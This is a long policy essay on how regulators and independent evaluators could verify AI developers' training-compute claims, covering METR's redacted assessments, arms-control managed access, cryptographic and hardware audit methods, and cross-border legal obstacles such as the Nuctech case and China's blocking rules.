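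METR chose its own methods and reached its own conclusions, but Anthropic controlled the evidence. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the company could decline individual requests. It could also redact any non-public information from the published text. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had kept the right to say that Anthropic had redacted evidence and to say whether METR's findings depended on it. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny reports that the withheld evidence includes intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

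In one of the published findings, METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's speed-up, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). An auditor could report in the same way that a model's training compute is above 10^25 FLOP.

METR also contradicted Anthropic in public. In August the company had said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. The private version of that document put the central estimate just below a factor of two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators, as Brinsa reports. Anthropic could also redact METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), but METR still told readers that the public version understated the acceleration. An outsider can evidently correct a company's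 public statement without publishing the evidence, as long as the company can't redact the conclusion.

Readers then have to trust the outsider. A committee of Britain's House of Commons asked Anthropic for the unredacted assessment, and the company refused on 4 December. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify and called this a trade-off. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day under the same heading. He argued that a good reason for not publishing something does not justify withholding it from a committee that would keep it confidential, and asked for a copy by 11 December.

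A compute audit would face this problem immediately. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as its examples of what is too commercially sensitive to publish.

### What companies have agreed to

METR has worked under several sets of terms in 2026. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It also published the findings of the six-day inquiry at OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach. Goyal and colleagues describe the terms of that inquiry. In October Anthropic gave a METR team desks, company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

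| Arrangement | What METR could use | What the company could withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, four companies | Their best internal models and non-public information | Any non-public information, and it could leave without public notice |
| Hugging Face inquiry, OpenAI | Six days on site, seven agreed questions | Non-public information, and use of the main model |
| Acceleration assessment, Anthropic | Eleven weeks of internal data and interviews | Any non-public information, and answers to individual requests |
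| Embedded team, Anthropic | Access like that of the company's own risk assessors | Information in categories fixed beforehand |

Giving developers the right to withdraw from a compute audit secretly would ruin it. The developer in the example could let the auditor in and withdraw if they asked about day 12, and nobody outside would know that an audit had begun.

Redaction categories fixed beforehand are better than a right to remove anything non-public, but Anthropic decides what falls into them. The company has compared the embedded team to resident bank examiners, but a bank can't redact an examiner's findings or end the examination.

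METR wrote in its Frontier Risk Report that it needs good relations with companies, and that this influenced how often it pushed back on redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main conclusions. In the Anthropic assessment, it noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access. Unlike Gujarat's auditors, METR doesn't depend on the companies for fees, but it does depend on them for access, which could have a similar effect.

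Anthropic plans to have embedded evaluators from several organisations monitor the compute shares it has begun to publish. METR had intended to check the split between capabilities and safety work during its eleven weeks, but Anthropic dropped that part midway, before METR reached a conclusion. The published shares are therefore unverified company claims for now. Even verified shares would not show the total compute used for a single model, but they would help an auditor account for a whole fleet of chips.

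An evaluator can also be a security risk. METR's *Updates* report that in 2026 attackers stole a key for using public models and later systematically probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but a developer could still reasonably insist that its logs stay in its own building.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that audits of AI safety can mean much yet, because companies do not make standardised claims about risk that can be clearly confirmed or refuted. A compute figure is much closer to such a claim, once both sides have agreed on the counting rules. That would allow a much simpler contract than METR's. The auditor would publish one of three agreed sentences, which the developer could not redact: the records support the figure, the records contradict it, or the company did not show enough to tell. The third option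 would stop a developer from blocking the audit by declining requests.

### What weapons inspectors may not see

Chemical companies faced the same conflict in the 1980s and 1990s, when governments negotiated inspections that could expose industrial secrets. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, any member state can demand a "challenge inspection" of a site in another member state. The convention's verification annex lets the inspected state protect secrets that are unrelated to the suspicion. This is managed access, and the annex lists what the state may do:

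- remove sensitive papers from offices
- cover equipment and displays, and log off computers
- limit the analysis of samples to whether chemicals listed in the convention are present
- have inspectors choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them
- in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to certain areas.

A state that covers an object must still make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the object has nothing to do with the suspicion. It might lift part of the cover, or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. The state and the inspectors negotiate these details during the inspection. If the state still refuses, the inspectors report how much access they got, and the convention's executive council, made up of 41 member states, considers what to conclude.

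The nuclear rules for managed access are stricter about what an inspection must establish. Under the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted in 1997, a state may ask for managed access to protect commercial secrets. But the arrangements must not prevent the agency from carrying out the work needed to provide credible assurance that the place contains no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

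Uranium enrichment plants are probably the closest parallel to a training cluster. The centrifuge design is secret, and inspectors check whether enrichment stays below a declared level. To do that, they need to see the pipework and take samples, but they don't need to see inside a centrifuge, and the operator may screen off parts that would reveal the design.

The developer that reported 8 × 10^24 FLOP could give an inspector managed access to its scheduler log, covering the names of unreleased models, the researchers' names, the code and the results, but leaving visible the chips, start and end of every job. The inspector would then see that the same 20,000 chips stayed busy for 18.4 days after the declared run, and ask what they were doing. The developer may refuse to uncover everything, but it has to show in some other way that this work did not train the disputed model, perhaps by letting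 one engineer examine a few jobs the inspector chooses, and it can't show this because the work did train the model.

Anthropic's terms with METR did not include this duty, so the company could decline a request without finding another way to answer the question.

No state had requested a challenge inspection by 2025, so nobody knows how those rules would work in a real dispute. The IAEA has far more inspection experience, but it deals with governments that have signed an agreement, and uranium leaves physical traces that a finished training run doesn't.

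Nuclear scientists have also designed equipment that shows inspectors only whether an object passes a check. Between 1996 and 2002 the US, Russia and the IAEA worked on ways to verify plutonium from dismantled weapons without revealing how the weapons were built. A closed system would measure the object and compare the results with agreed values, including a minimum mass. The inspectors would see only a green or a red light. The part that holds back the measurements is called an information barrier. The three parties never put the system into regular use.

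A compute threshold suits an information barrier well, since the question is again whether a quantity exceeds a limit. It is also far easier to build one for a log than for a warhead:

1. Both sides read the source code of a short program that adds up the compute in a scheduler log.
2. They install it on a new laptop with no network connection, in the developer's office.
3. The developer loads the log and its utilisation readings.
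4. The program displays "above" or "below" 10^25, and a hash of the log.
5. The auditor compares the hash with those the developer deposited during the run, and the developer keeps the laptop.

Because each side may suspect the other of tampering with the laptop, they could buy several identical ones and let either side pick one at random to take apart. A developer and an auditor could do all of this now, since it requires no new technology. But like a hash chain, the program can't detect a label that was false from the start.

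### Methods that need no reader

More ambitious methods try to check the computation itself. Many follow the pattern set by Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Shavit proposed that software built into the chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory, in a form that an inspector could retrieve later. The developer would keep enough information to prove which training run had produced each snapshot, and governments would track chips from the factory onwards so that nobody could secretly stockpile them.

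In the example, the real run took about 72,000 steps a day. A snapshot from the end of day 20 would hold weights from around step 1,440,000, but the declared run ended at about step 830,000. No declared run would explain the snapshot. The developer could not fix this with a false label, because the snapshot comes from the chip's memory and not from the scheduler.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe a broader approach, with six largely independent ways to verify what large numbers of chips are doing. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, such as whistleblowers. A cheat would have to defeat all six, so no single one has to be perfect. They also warn that many of the technologies still have to be built or tested against determined attackers. They were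 writing about states that distrust each other. A regulator dealing with a company on its own territory has an easier job because it can also impose fines and conduct searches.

Four methods could apply to a compute claim:

| Method | What goes in | What the auditor gets | Who must trust whom | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed records with a random sample | Every log entry, as a hash | A few entries, and proof that nobody changed them | The auditor trusts the developer to have logged every job | Ordinary software |
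| A total from trusted hardware | Counts that each chip signs | One total, or "above" or "below" | Both trust the chipmaker | Chips can sign reports, but lack tamper-proof counters |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Sealed records, or the whole run | Proof that the total is under a limit | For records, the auditor trusts the developer's entries | Feasible for records, not for a large run |
| Recorded network traffic | Data passing between servers | Whether the traffic fits the declared work | The developer trusts the recorder not to leak, and the auditor trusts it to see every cable | Needs development and testing |

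### Opening a few sealed entries

A hash chain reveals changes to a log, but the auditor needs every entry to recalculate it. A hash tree, which cryptographers call a Merkle tree, lets the developer reveal one entry and keep the rest sealed:

1. The developer adds a long random number to each entry, so that nobody can guess the contents, and hashes it.
2. It joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. It repeats this with the results until a single hash, the root, is left.
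3. It deposits the root with the auditor every night.
4. Later the auditor picks entries at random. For each one, the developer reveals the entry, its random number and the hashes that lead from it up to the root.
5. The auditor recalculates the root and compares it with the deposited one.

The example's cluster produces 28.8 million entries a day. Each level of the tree halves the number of hashes, so the path from one entry to the root takes only 25 hashes, or 800 bytes. An auditor who picks 14 entries at random is very likely to pick at least one from the hidden part of the run. The auditor would see only those 14 of the 2.6 billion entries from a 90-day quarter, and a competitor could learn very little from them.

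An entry from day 20 might still be labelled "research". To test that label, the auditor asks for the job's code and data and the last checkpoint before that entry. A machine with no outside connection then repeats a short stretch of the work, and the auditor compares the result with the hash of the next checkpoint. If the developer supplies code from a harmless experiment instead, the result won't match a checkpoint from a 100-billion-parameter model.

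Rerunning ten minutes of work on 20,000 chips takes about 3,300 chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, 14 such tests would cost about $93,000, far less than an audit at $1 million. But the developer has to keep the checkpoints from the start and end of each sampled stretch, and most developers delete them. The repeated work also may not match exactly. Large groups of chips can add the same numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding, and even a tiny difference gives a completely different hash. The developer would have to set up its software to repeat calculations exactly, which would slow it somewhat, or the auditor would have to see the checkpoints, not just their hashes, and accept a close match.

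### A total from the chips themselves

The chips could do the counting instead of the developer. Each chip would count its own operations for each job and sign the count with a secret key installed by the manufacturer. A program in a protected part of a processor would check the signatures, add up 20,000 counts and release only the total. The auditor would verify the total with the manufacturer's public key without seeing the utilisation or the dates.

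Part of the technology for this already exists. NVIDIA's H100 can sign a report on its own state that lets a customer check that a rented chip is genuine and runs approved software in a secure mode. The report does not give an amount of computation, and tamper-resistant counters to measure it are still missing.

Keys can also leak. The makers of these protected processors designed them mostly to stop snooping by other customers and the cloud company, not physical tampering by the owner. In October 2025 academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment worth less than $1,000 to read data from the memory connections of Intel and AMD servers. They extracted signing keys and could then fake the secure state, including for attached NVIDIA chips. A developer that owns its cluster has years of undisturbed access to the hardware, so inspectors would have to seal the servers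 and check the seals.

A correct total could still mislead. The developer might leave out half its chips, so the auditor needs an independent list of serial numbers. The counters would also include recomputation, which the EU's guidelines exclude, and miss compute used to generate synthetic data on another cluster. The manufacturer isn't always neutral, either. Google trains Gemini on chips it designs itself, so an auditor who relied on Google's keys would be trusting the company under audit.

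### Proving that a total is below the limit

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data. The developer's software turns a calculation into a long list of equations and produces a short file for the auditor to check. If the file passes, whoever produced it almost certainly has numbers that satisfy all the equations.

The simpler use is to prove a claim about records. The developer has already deposited hashes of its job entries. It now proves that the entries behind those hashes, when multiplied by the chips' speed and utilisation and added up, come to less than 10^25. Current proof software can easily handle a sum of a few thousand numbers. The auditor learns only that the total is under the threshold.

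The statement has to include utilisation, because without it the bound is too loose. At 100% utilisation, the example's cluster would pass 10^25 FLOP in less than six days, so even the false 11.6-day run would exceed the threshold. A regulator could require the developer to assume 60%, the top of the usual range, unless it submitted signed measurements. The false run would then come to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is still above the threshold, so the developer would have to open its records.

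A proof about the run itself would be far stronger. The developer would prove that training from random weights on 13.3 trillion tokens produces exactly the model it is selling. The regulator would supply a random number from which the developer had to derive the starting weights, so that it could not start from a model it had already trained in secret. The proof would establish an upper limit on the main run's compute without relying on logs. In the example, the developer could not produce this proof, because its model was trained on 34.6 trillion tokens. The compute used to generate synthetic data would need a separate proof.

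These proofs take too long to generate. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh et al., 2024) reports taking 15 minutes to prove one training step of an image classifier with 10 million parameters, though checking the finished proof took a fraction of a second. At that rate, proving the example's 2.2 million steps would take more than 60 years, even before accounting for the fact that each step involves a model 10,000 times larger and vastly more data. Better algorithms and specialized chips will shorten this, but proving a run of 10^25 FLOP would require a speedup of many orders of magnitude.

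### Recording the traffic between servers

An auditor can check a cluster's network traffic, which the scheduler's labels can't alter. During training, the chips combine their corrections to the weights at every step, which sends large bursts of data between servers. The run in the example takes a step about every 1.2 seconds. A device that only counted bytes would show bursts at that interval for 30 days, although the developer says they ended on day 12. The developer could claim that a research job produced bursts at the same interval, so the auditor would also want to see the content of the traffic.

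The network carries too much data to store all of it. H100 servers commonly have a network connection of 50 gigabytes per second for each chip, so 20,000 chips could send up to a petabyte every second. A recorder could hash the data as it passes and store the full content only at moments it picks at random. Recording one second a day from 25 of the 2,500 servers would produce at most 300 terabytes over the run, which fits in a single storage rack.

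The recorder would encrypt what it stores, and opening it would require both the developer's key and the auditor's. The auditor would later choose one second of the recorded traffic. The developer would then give the matching code, data and checkpoint to a closed machine, which would repeat the work and report whether it generates the same traffic. If the developer had falsely declared day 20 as research, it would need research code that happens to produce the traffic of a 100-billion-parameter training run to pass the check.

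The developer and the auditor would have to agree on the recorder's design before the run starts. The developer will worry that a device with access to everything on its network could leak the weights, so the recorder must have no way to transmit. The auditor will worry about cables that bypass the recorder. The recorder can't detect these, so somebody independent would have to walk through the hall and trace the wiring.

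## Data centres in other countries

An EU inspector can physically inspect a cluster in Texas or Malaysia only if the government there agrees, and most large AI clusters are outside the EU. In a dataset that Konstantin Pilz and colleagues published in 2025, the United States had about 75% of the total performance of AI supercomputers, China had 15%, and all other countries, including EU members, had about 10%.

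Suppose the developer in the example has its head office in California, its 20,000 chips in Malaysia and customers in the EU. To check its figure thoroughly, the Commission would have to apply EU rules to a Californian company, order it to hand over a log stored in Malaysia, and send inspectors to see the chips. In the *Lotus* case (1927), the Permanent Court of International Justice held that states have wide freedom to apply their laws to events abroad, but may not use their powers on another state's territory without permission. The Commission can make rules for the developer and demand its log because the developer wants to sell in the EU and can face penalties there. The inspectors would need Malaysia's consent, even if the developer agreed to the visit.

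### What market access gives the Commission

The AI Act applies to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever its offices or chips are. A provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative under Article 54, and the AI Office can contact the representative in addition to the provider or instead of it. The representative must cooperate with the Office. If it has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the Office why.

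In the example, a representative who saw an invoice for 30 days and a file that gives 11.6 days would therefore have to report the discrepancy. But representatives mostly see what the provider sends them, which need not include the logs. The exemption for open models also covers the duty to appoint a representative, so if a foreign developer understates the compute of an open model, the Office might have nobody in the EU to question.

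The Office could still send its Article 91 request to California. The request covers information the provider has, so the log's location in Malaysia should not matter. Collecting a fine is harder, because courts in the member states enforce the Commission's fines but American courts traditionally refuse to collect fines for other governments. This hardly matters for OpenAI or Google, which earn a great deal in Europe. A small laboratory that gives its weights away and has no European assets could ignore the fine, and an order to withdraw the model would not delete the copies people had already downloaded.

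### Nuctech's mailboxes in China

The leading EU dispute about records held abroad concerns Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners. In April 2024 the Commission raided Nuctech's Polish and Dutch subsidiaries under the Foreign Subsidies Regulation, which covers companies unfairly supported by foreign governments. Inspectors asked for several employees' mailboxes, and the subsidiaries replied that these were on their parent company's servers in China. The Commission told them to preserve the mailboxes and hand them over. The subsidiaries asked the General Court to suspend the demand.

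In *Nuctech Warsaw Company Limited and Nuctech Netherlands v Commission* (2024), the president of the EU General Court refused the two subsidiaries' application in August 2024. He reasoned that the Commission may request information from companies outside the EU when it investigates conduct that has foreseeable, immediate and substantial effects inside it, because otherwise companies could defeat an investigation by storing their data elsewhere. The subsidiaries had also not explained why their staff could not open the mailboxes from laptops in Europe. They had neither asked the Chinese authorities for permission nor suggested a lawful alternative.

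This decision was about urgent relief, and the main case still matters. Batchelor, Junck and colleagues (2024), in *EU Court Upholds Commission's Power To Demand Data Held by Foreign Companies*, point out that the decision did not settle whether a subsidiary must fetch data it can't access itself. They advise companies to consider separating their systems so that they can prove a lack of access. An AI developer might do this for good security reasons, and an inspector at its European sales office would then find nothing.

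In March 2025 the Court of Justice also refused to suspend the demand (Simmons & Simmons, *FSR and Nuctech*, 2026). It treated possible Chinese fines as financial harm and found the risk of criminal punishment too uncertain. The General Court heard the main case on 14 April 2026. VBB, the law firm that represents Nuctech, says in *EU Foreign Subsidies Regulation (FSR)* (2026) that the dispute now concerns 21 mailboxes that the company had archived before any suspicion arose. *Nuctech's IT choices in focus as EU judges weigh demands* (Crofts, 2026) reports that Nuctech's lawyers defended its freedom to organise its computers as it likes, while the Commission's lawyers said that companies active in Europe must not hinder its investigations. The court had not ruled by mid-June, and Simmons & Simmons expect the judgment to influence other fields, possibly including AI law.

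If the Commission loses the Nuctech case, the ruling would probably weaken requests under Article 91 less than it would weaken inspections. Nuctech's lawyers argue that the subsidiaries cannot reach the parent's data, but the AI Office can send its request to the company that trained the model.

British courts have reached different results under different laws on whether authorities can demand documents from foreign companies. Batchelor and colleagues describe a 2021 ruling that the Serious Fraud Office could not use its domestic powers to make a foreign company produce documents held abroad. In 2023 the Court of Appeal let the competition authority demand documents from the German parent companies of BMW and Volkswagen, because it found that Parliament had implicitly meant competition law to reach abroad. A new law on compute claims should therefore say explicitly that it covers logs held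 in other countries.

### Microsoft's emails in Dublin

Congress settled a similar dispute in the US. In December 2013 a judge in New York issued a warrant for the emails of a Microsoft customer in a drug investigation. Microsoft stored the emails in Dublin and refused to produce them. An appeals court sided with the company in 2016, ruling that the Stored Communications Act of 1986 did not apply abroad. The Supreme Court heard the government's appeal in February 2018, but Congress passed the CLOUD Act a month later and the Court dropped the case without deciding it.

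Under the CLOUD Act, companies that provide communications, storage or computing services to the public must produce data in their "possession, custody, or control", even if it is stored abroad. If the developer in the example rented its chips from an American cloud company, US prosecutors could use the Act to get records from Malaysia. They would still need a warrant, court order or subpoena, as they would for records held in the United States. The Act does not give regulators a new reason to investigate, and it does not cover a developer's private cluster.

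The US can usually demand a developer's own logs with an ordinary subpoena, even when they are stored abroad, because courts look at who controls a document. In 1983 a judge fined Marc Rich, a Swiss commodity trading company, $50,000 a day for withholding documents from an American tax investigation. But the Swiss government seized the documents when the company prepared to send them.

The CLOUD Act also allows agreements under which foreign authorities can request data directly from American service providers. Britain and Australia have such agreements, but they cover serious crime, so a regulator could not use them for a routine check of a compute figure.

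### Laws that forbid cooperation

Article 36 of China's Data Security Law forbids organisations and individuals in China from giving data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement authorities without official approval. In serious cases, a company can be fined up to 5 million yuan (about €600,000) and lose its business licence. The AI Act's maximum fine for refusing an information request is much higher, at least €15 million, but the risk of losing its licence could easily lead a Chinese developer to withhold the log.

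In April 2026 China added rules against what it considers improper use of foreign law on its territory. White & Case's *China issues new countering improper extraterritorial jurisdiction regulations* (2026) explains that the Justice Ministry leads in deciding whether a foreign measure is improper. If the measure is found improper, nobody may help carry it out without the ministry's permission, which it can grant case by case. Foreign organisations that take part in such measures can be put on a list of "malicious entities", according to Xinhua's *China issues rules on countermeasures against foreign states' unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2026). The government can freeze listed organisations' assets and restrict their trade with China. Affected Chinese companies can sue for compensation.

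The Justice Ministry first used the rules on 15 May, a month after the Nuctech hearing. Geopolitechs' *Nuctech Case And A Clash Between China's Anti-Extraterritorial Blocking Rules* (2026) translates the order, which forbids any organisation or individual to assist the EU's cross-border inquiry. China Daily's *EU cross-border probe unfair* (2026) reports a second order on 19 August, after the Commission asked for records in China while reviewing a planned purchase by the online retailer JD.com. Geopolitechs thinks the first order also applies to lawyers and technicians. If so, a cloud engineer in Beijing who copied a scheduler log for the AI Office after a similar order would be breaking Chinese law.

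Before these orders, a company had to persuade European judges that Chinese law prevented it from cooperating. Now it can show them a government order, though this may not help much. In trade cases, the Commission has treated such refusals as a failure to cooperate and drawn its own conclusions. Geopolitechs describes a 2010–2011 investigation of Chinese paper producers in which banks withheld their loan files. The Commission used much higher interest rates from elsewhere instead and concluded that the producers had received large subsidies.

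The AI Act doesn't expressly let the Commission assume that a missing compute figure is above 10^25 FLOP. But the Commission could designate the model on other grounds, such as its capabilities or number of users. The developer would then have the same duties, and the Commission wouldn't have to prove how much compute the developer had used. For an important model, this is probably the better response to a blocking order.

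France has had a blocking law since 1968. It forbids anyone to supply economic or technical information as evidence for foreign proceedings unless a treaty allows it. The penalties are up to six months in prison and a fine of up to €18,000, or €90,000 for a company. The law could apply to a subpoena from California's Attorney General for the training logs of Mistral, a French developer, but it would not apply to a request from the European Commission, which applies EU law.

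Foreign courts have given the French law little weight. In 1987 the US Supreme Court held that American judges, after weighing both countries' interests, could order the French aircraft maker Aérospatiale to produce documents despite the ban. Batchelor and colleagues report that in 2024 an English judge ordered French carmakers to disclose documents because there was no real risk that France would prosecute them. China's orders name a particular investigation and come directly from the government, so a company could more easily show a real risk of prosecution.

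The EU also restricts foreign access to data. Since September 2025, its Data Act has required cloud companies to protect non-personal data held in the EU from foreign governments if handing it over would conflict with EU or national law. An American cloud company might therefore have to resist a US government demand for logs held in Frankfurt, as Nuctech is resisting one from the European Commission.

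A company caught between two such laws can ask for permission or offer a substitute. According to Batchelor and colleagues, the US Justice Department expects companies that cite foreign law to prove that it applies and to suggest lawful alternatives. A developer could offer to run the log through a sealed laptop in its own country and send only the word "above" or "below" abroad. That would still give information to a foreign authority, but a ministry would find it much easier to approve than the release of a year of job records. Once the ministry had issued a blocking order, the developer would need its permission to send even that one word.

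### How American inspectors got into China

Auditing offers the best precedent for cross-border inspections. Foreign accountants who audit companies listed in the US must accept inspections by the PCAOB, the US audit regulator. The PCAOB inspects firms in more than 50 jurisdictions, but authorities in mainland China obstructed its inspections there and in Hong Kong for years, arguing that audit papers might contain state secrets.

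The risk to investors became clear in April 2020, when Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed in New York, disclosed that staff had fabricated about $300 million of sales. That December, Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act. It required American exchanges to stop trading a company's shares if the PCAOB found for three consecutive years that a foreign government was blocking full inspections of the company's auditor. The PCAOB made its first such finding about China and Hong Kong in December 2021.

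On 26 August 2022, 20 months after the law passed, the PCAOB signed an agreement with China's securities regulator and finance ministry. A fact sheet from the PCAOB (2022) gives the conditions for complete access:

- The PCAOB alone chooses which firms and audits to inspect and which violations to investigate, without consulting the Chinese authorities.
- Inspectors see complete audit papers with nothing blacked out, and can keep what they need.
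- They can interview and take testimony from everyone involved in an audit.

The PCAOB then tested whether China would keep the agreement. It sent more than 30 staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks to inspect KPMG's firm in mainland China and PwC's in Hong Kong. They selected the kinds of audit that China had previously refused to open, including those of large state-owned companies. When one firm disclosed new information on the first day, they added another audit, bringing the total to eight. They asked for documents to leave Hong Kong in two batches, halfway through and at the end, and both arrived on time. In December 2022 the PCAOB withdrew its finding of obstruction. In the same month, Congress shortened the period of obstruction that triggers a trading ban from three years to two.

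The American inspections, which the Chinese authorities had allowed, found serious faults. The first reports, published in May 2023, criticised all four of the audits inspected at KPMG's firm and three of the four at PwC's. In November 2023 the PCAOB fined three Chinese firms and four people a total of $7.9 million, according to its *All International Updates*.

The arrangement has lasted, though it depends on both governments. The PCAOB must reconsider access at least once a year. Its *Board Determinations Under the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act* listed no finding of obstruction in effect at the end of 2025. In October 2026 its chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in China and watched inspections in Shanghai, as politicians in Washington scrutinised the agreement more closely (China Economic Review, *US top auditor visits China for inspections*, 2026). The American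 side said it would not lower its standards for inspections in China, according to Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026).

A similar law for compute claims could suspend sales of AI models from any country that blocked checks for two years in a row. Its conditions would need to be as specific as the PCAOB's, because a government could otherwise let inspectors in but choose which records they see. The law should also require inspectors to test the records the host country is least willing to show, which for a computing cluster are the records of jobs labelled as research.

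The threat of delisting worked because hundreds of Chinese companies wanted American investors. Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. They cited costs and paperwork, but leaving also meant that the PCAOB could not inspect their future audits. A government could likewise keep its most sensitive models at home and show inspectors only the logs of the others.

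The EU would also use such a law mainly against the US, where most of the leading developers are. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules hurt American technology companies. The EU needs those chips, so the US could respond to a ban on models by banning chip exports, which would hurt Europe more than the model ban would hurt the US.

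### Visits to exported chips

American officials already visit some foreign data centres to see whether exported chips are where the buyer said they would be. BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, carries out these end-use checks before it approves a licence or after the goods arrive. It completes roughly 1,000 to 1,500 a year for many kinds of goods, including aircraft parts and laboratory equipment.

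BIS needs the host government's consent to visit a buyer, and in China the commerce ministry arranges the visits. BIS therefore also puts pressure on governments by restricting buyers' access to American goods. Under an October 2022 policy, if a foreign government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS can put the buyer on its Unverified List, which makes exports to that buyer harder. After another 60 days, BIS can begin moving the buyer to the Entity List, which usually cuts the buyer off from the controlled goods. In August 2023, BIS removed 27 Chinese organisations from the Unverified List after successful checks.

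These visits are designed to find diverted goods. An official in Malaysia could compare the chips' serial numbers with the export papers, but would normally have no reason to ask how long a training run lasted. The visits also miss chips that smugglers moved without a licence. BIS has only about a dozen export control officers posted abroad.

Export licences could do more, because BIS can attach conditions to them. In September 2024 it opened a programme for trusted foreign data centres whose operators had to keep records and accept on-site reviews. A licence for 20,000 chips could similarly require the buyer to keep its scheduler log for five years and show it to visiting officials. This would help the US, but it would help the EU only if the US shared what it found, and it would not cover chips made in China.

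### Inspections that states agree to

Researchers have proposed treaties under which states would check one another's AI development. These treaties would mainly limit dangerous training runs, but inspectors would need much the same evidence to test a compute claim.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that visits to count chips could start immediately if governments allowed them. It recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret buildings, because few companies make advanced chips and developers can split a training run across sites. The developer in the example could put 5,000 chips in each of four countries, and each government would see only a quarter of the run.

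Auditors could also use signals from a chip to help check where it is without a visit. A server sends the chip a message and times the signed reply. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the signal takes 10 milliseconds to go there and back, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. Using several servers in different places can narrow down the location. But anyone who extracts the chip's secret key can send the signed reply from somewhere else.

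The same study suggests limiting the connections between groups of chips. For example, a group of 128 chips might have fast internal links and a slow external link, which could send text to customers but would be too slow to exchange the corrections that a large training run needs. Inspectors could then check the cables at a site that only serves customers, without examining its logs. They would still need to find out what the unrestricted clusters were doing, which the study describes as difficult.

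Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, are more pessimistic about the present and more hopeful about the next few years. They conclude that states could not verify rules about data-centre computations today, but could after five years of serious effort. States would install special-purpose monitoring hardware in their data centres and run checks on secret data in another data centre, built for this purpose and examined by both sides. Their conclusions differ partly because they assume that training can move to many small sites with little loss of efficiency, and that armies and intelligence agencies will use the same technology. Checking a commercial compute claim should be easier than verifying rules under those conditions.

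The main political obstacle has been described as a trade-off between transparency and security, since a state may believe that the openness needed to prove its compliance also makes it less safe. A cluster that trains a chatbot may also analyse satellite images for the army, and a foreign inspector who reads its log could learn how much computing power the army uses. A state may also suspect that the inspectors are spies, or worry that it will comply while a rival cheats.

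Much depends on who inspects, and other fields offer several models.

| Who inspects | Precedent | What would make it work | Why a state might refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| The host's own regulator, which shares its findings | EU-Swiss competition agreement of 2013 | Trust between the two regulators | Its companies' secrets would go abroad |
| A foreign regulator, with local help | PCAOB in China | Market access worth keeping | Foreign officials would act on its territory |
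| Inspectors that two rivals send to each other | Missile treaty of 1987 | Both sides are equally exposed | Fear of spying |
| An international agency | International Atomic Energy Agency | Staff from many countries, common rules | Secrets could leak to many governments |

When the EU needs to check a data centre in a friendly country, the host's own regulator is the most realistic choice. Malaysian officials, for example, could copy the scheduler log and question the staff without anyone from Brussels entering the building. The EU-Swiss agreement lets competition authorities exchange evidence they have already collected, under strict limits on its use. An AI agreement would also have to let one regulator ask the other to collect evidence. The host would need a law letting its officials demand compute records, and the US has no such law in regular use.

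Rival states would probably insist on sending their own inspectors. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk and Soviet inspectors lived beside one in Utah. Each side could keep up to 30 inspectors at the other's site, and the arrangement lasted 13 years. They watched what left the gates and measured containers large enough to hold a banned missile. Inspectors at a data centre could similarly count chips at the gate, but they wouldn't see a trained model leave over a network cable.

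If a state refuses all inspections, others can still monitor its data centres from outside. Wasil and colleagues list satellite images, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence among the methods that don't need access to the site. These could reveal a new building with power and cooling for 20,000 chips, but not whether those chips trained one model for 11.6 days or for 30.
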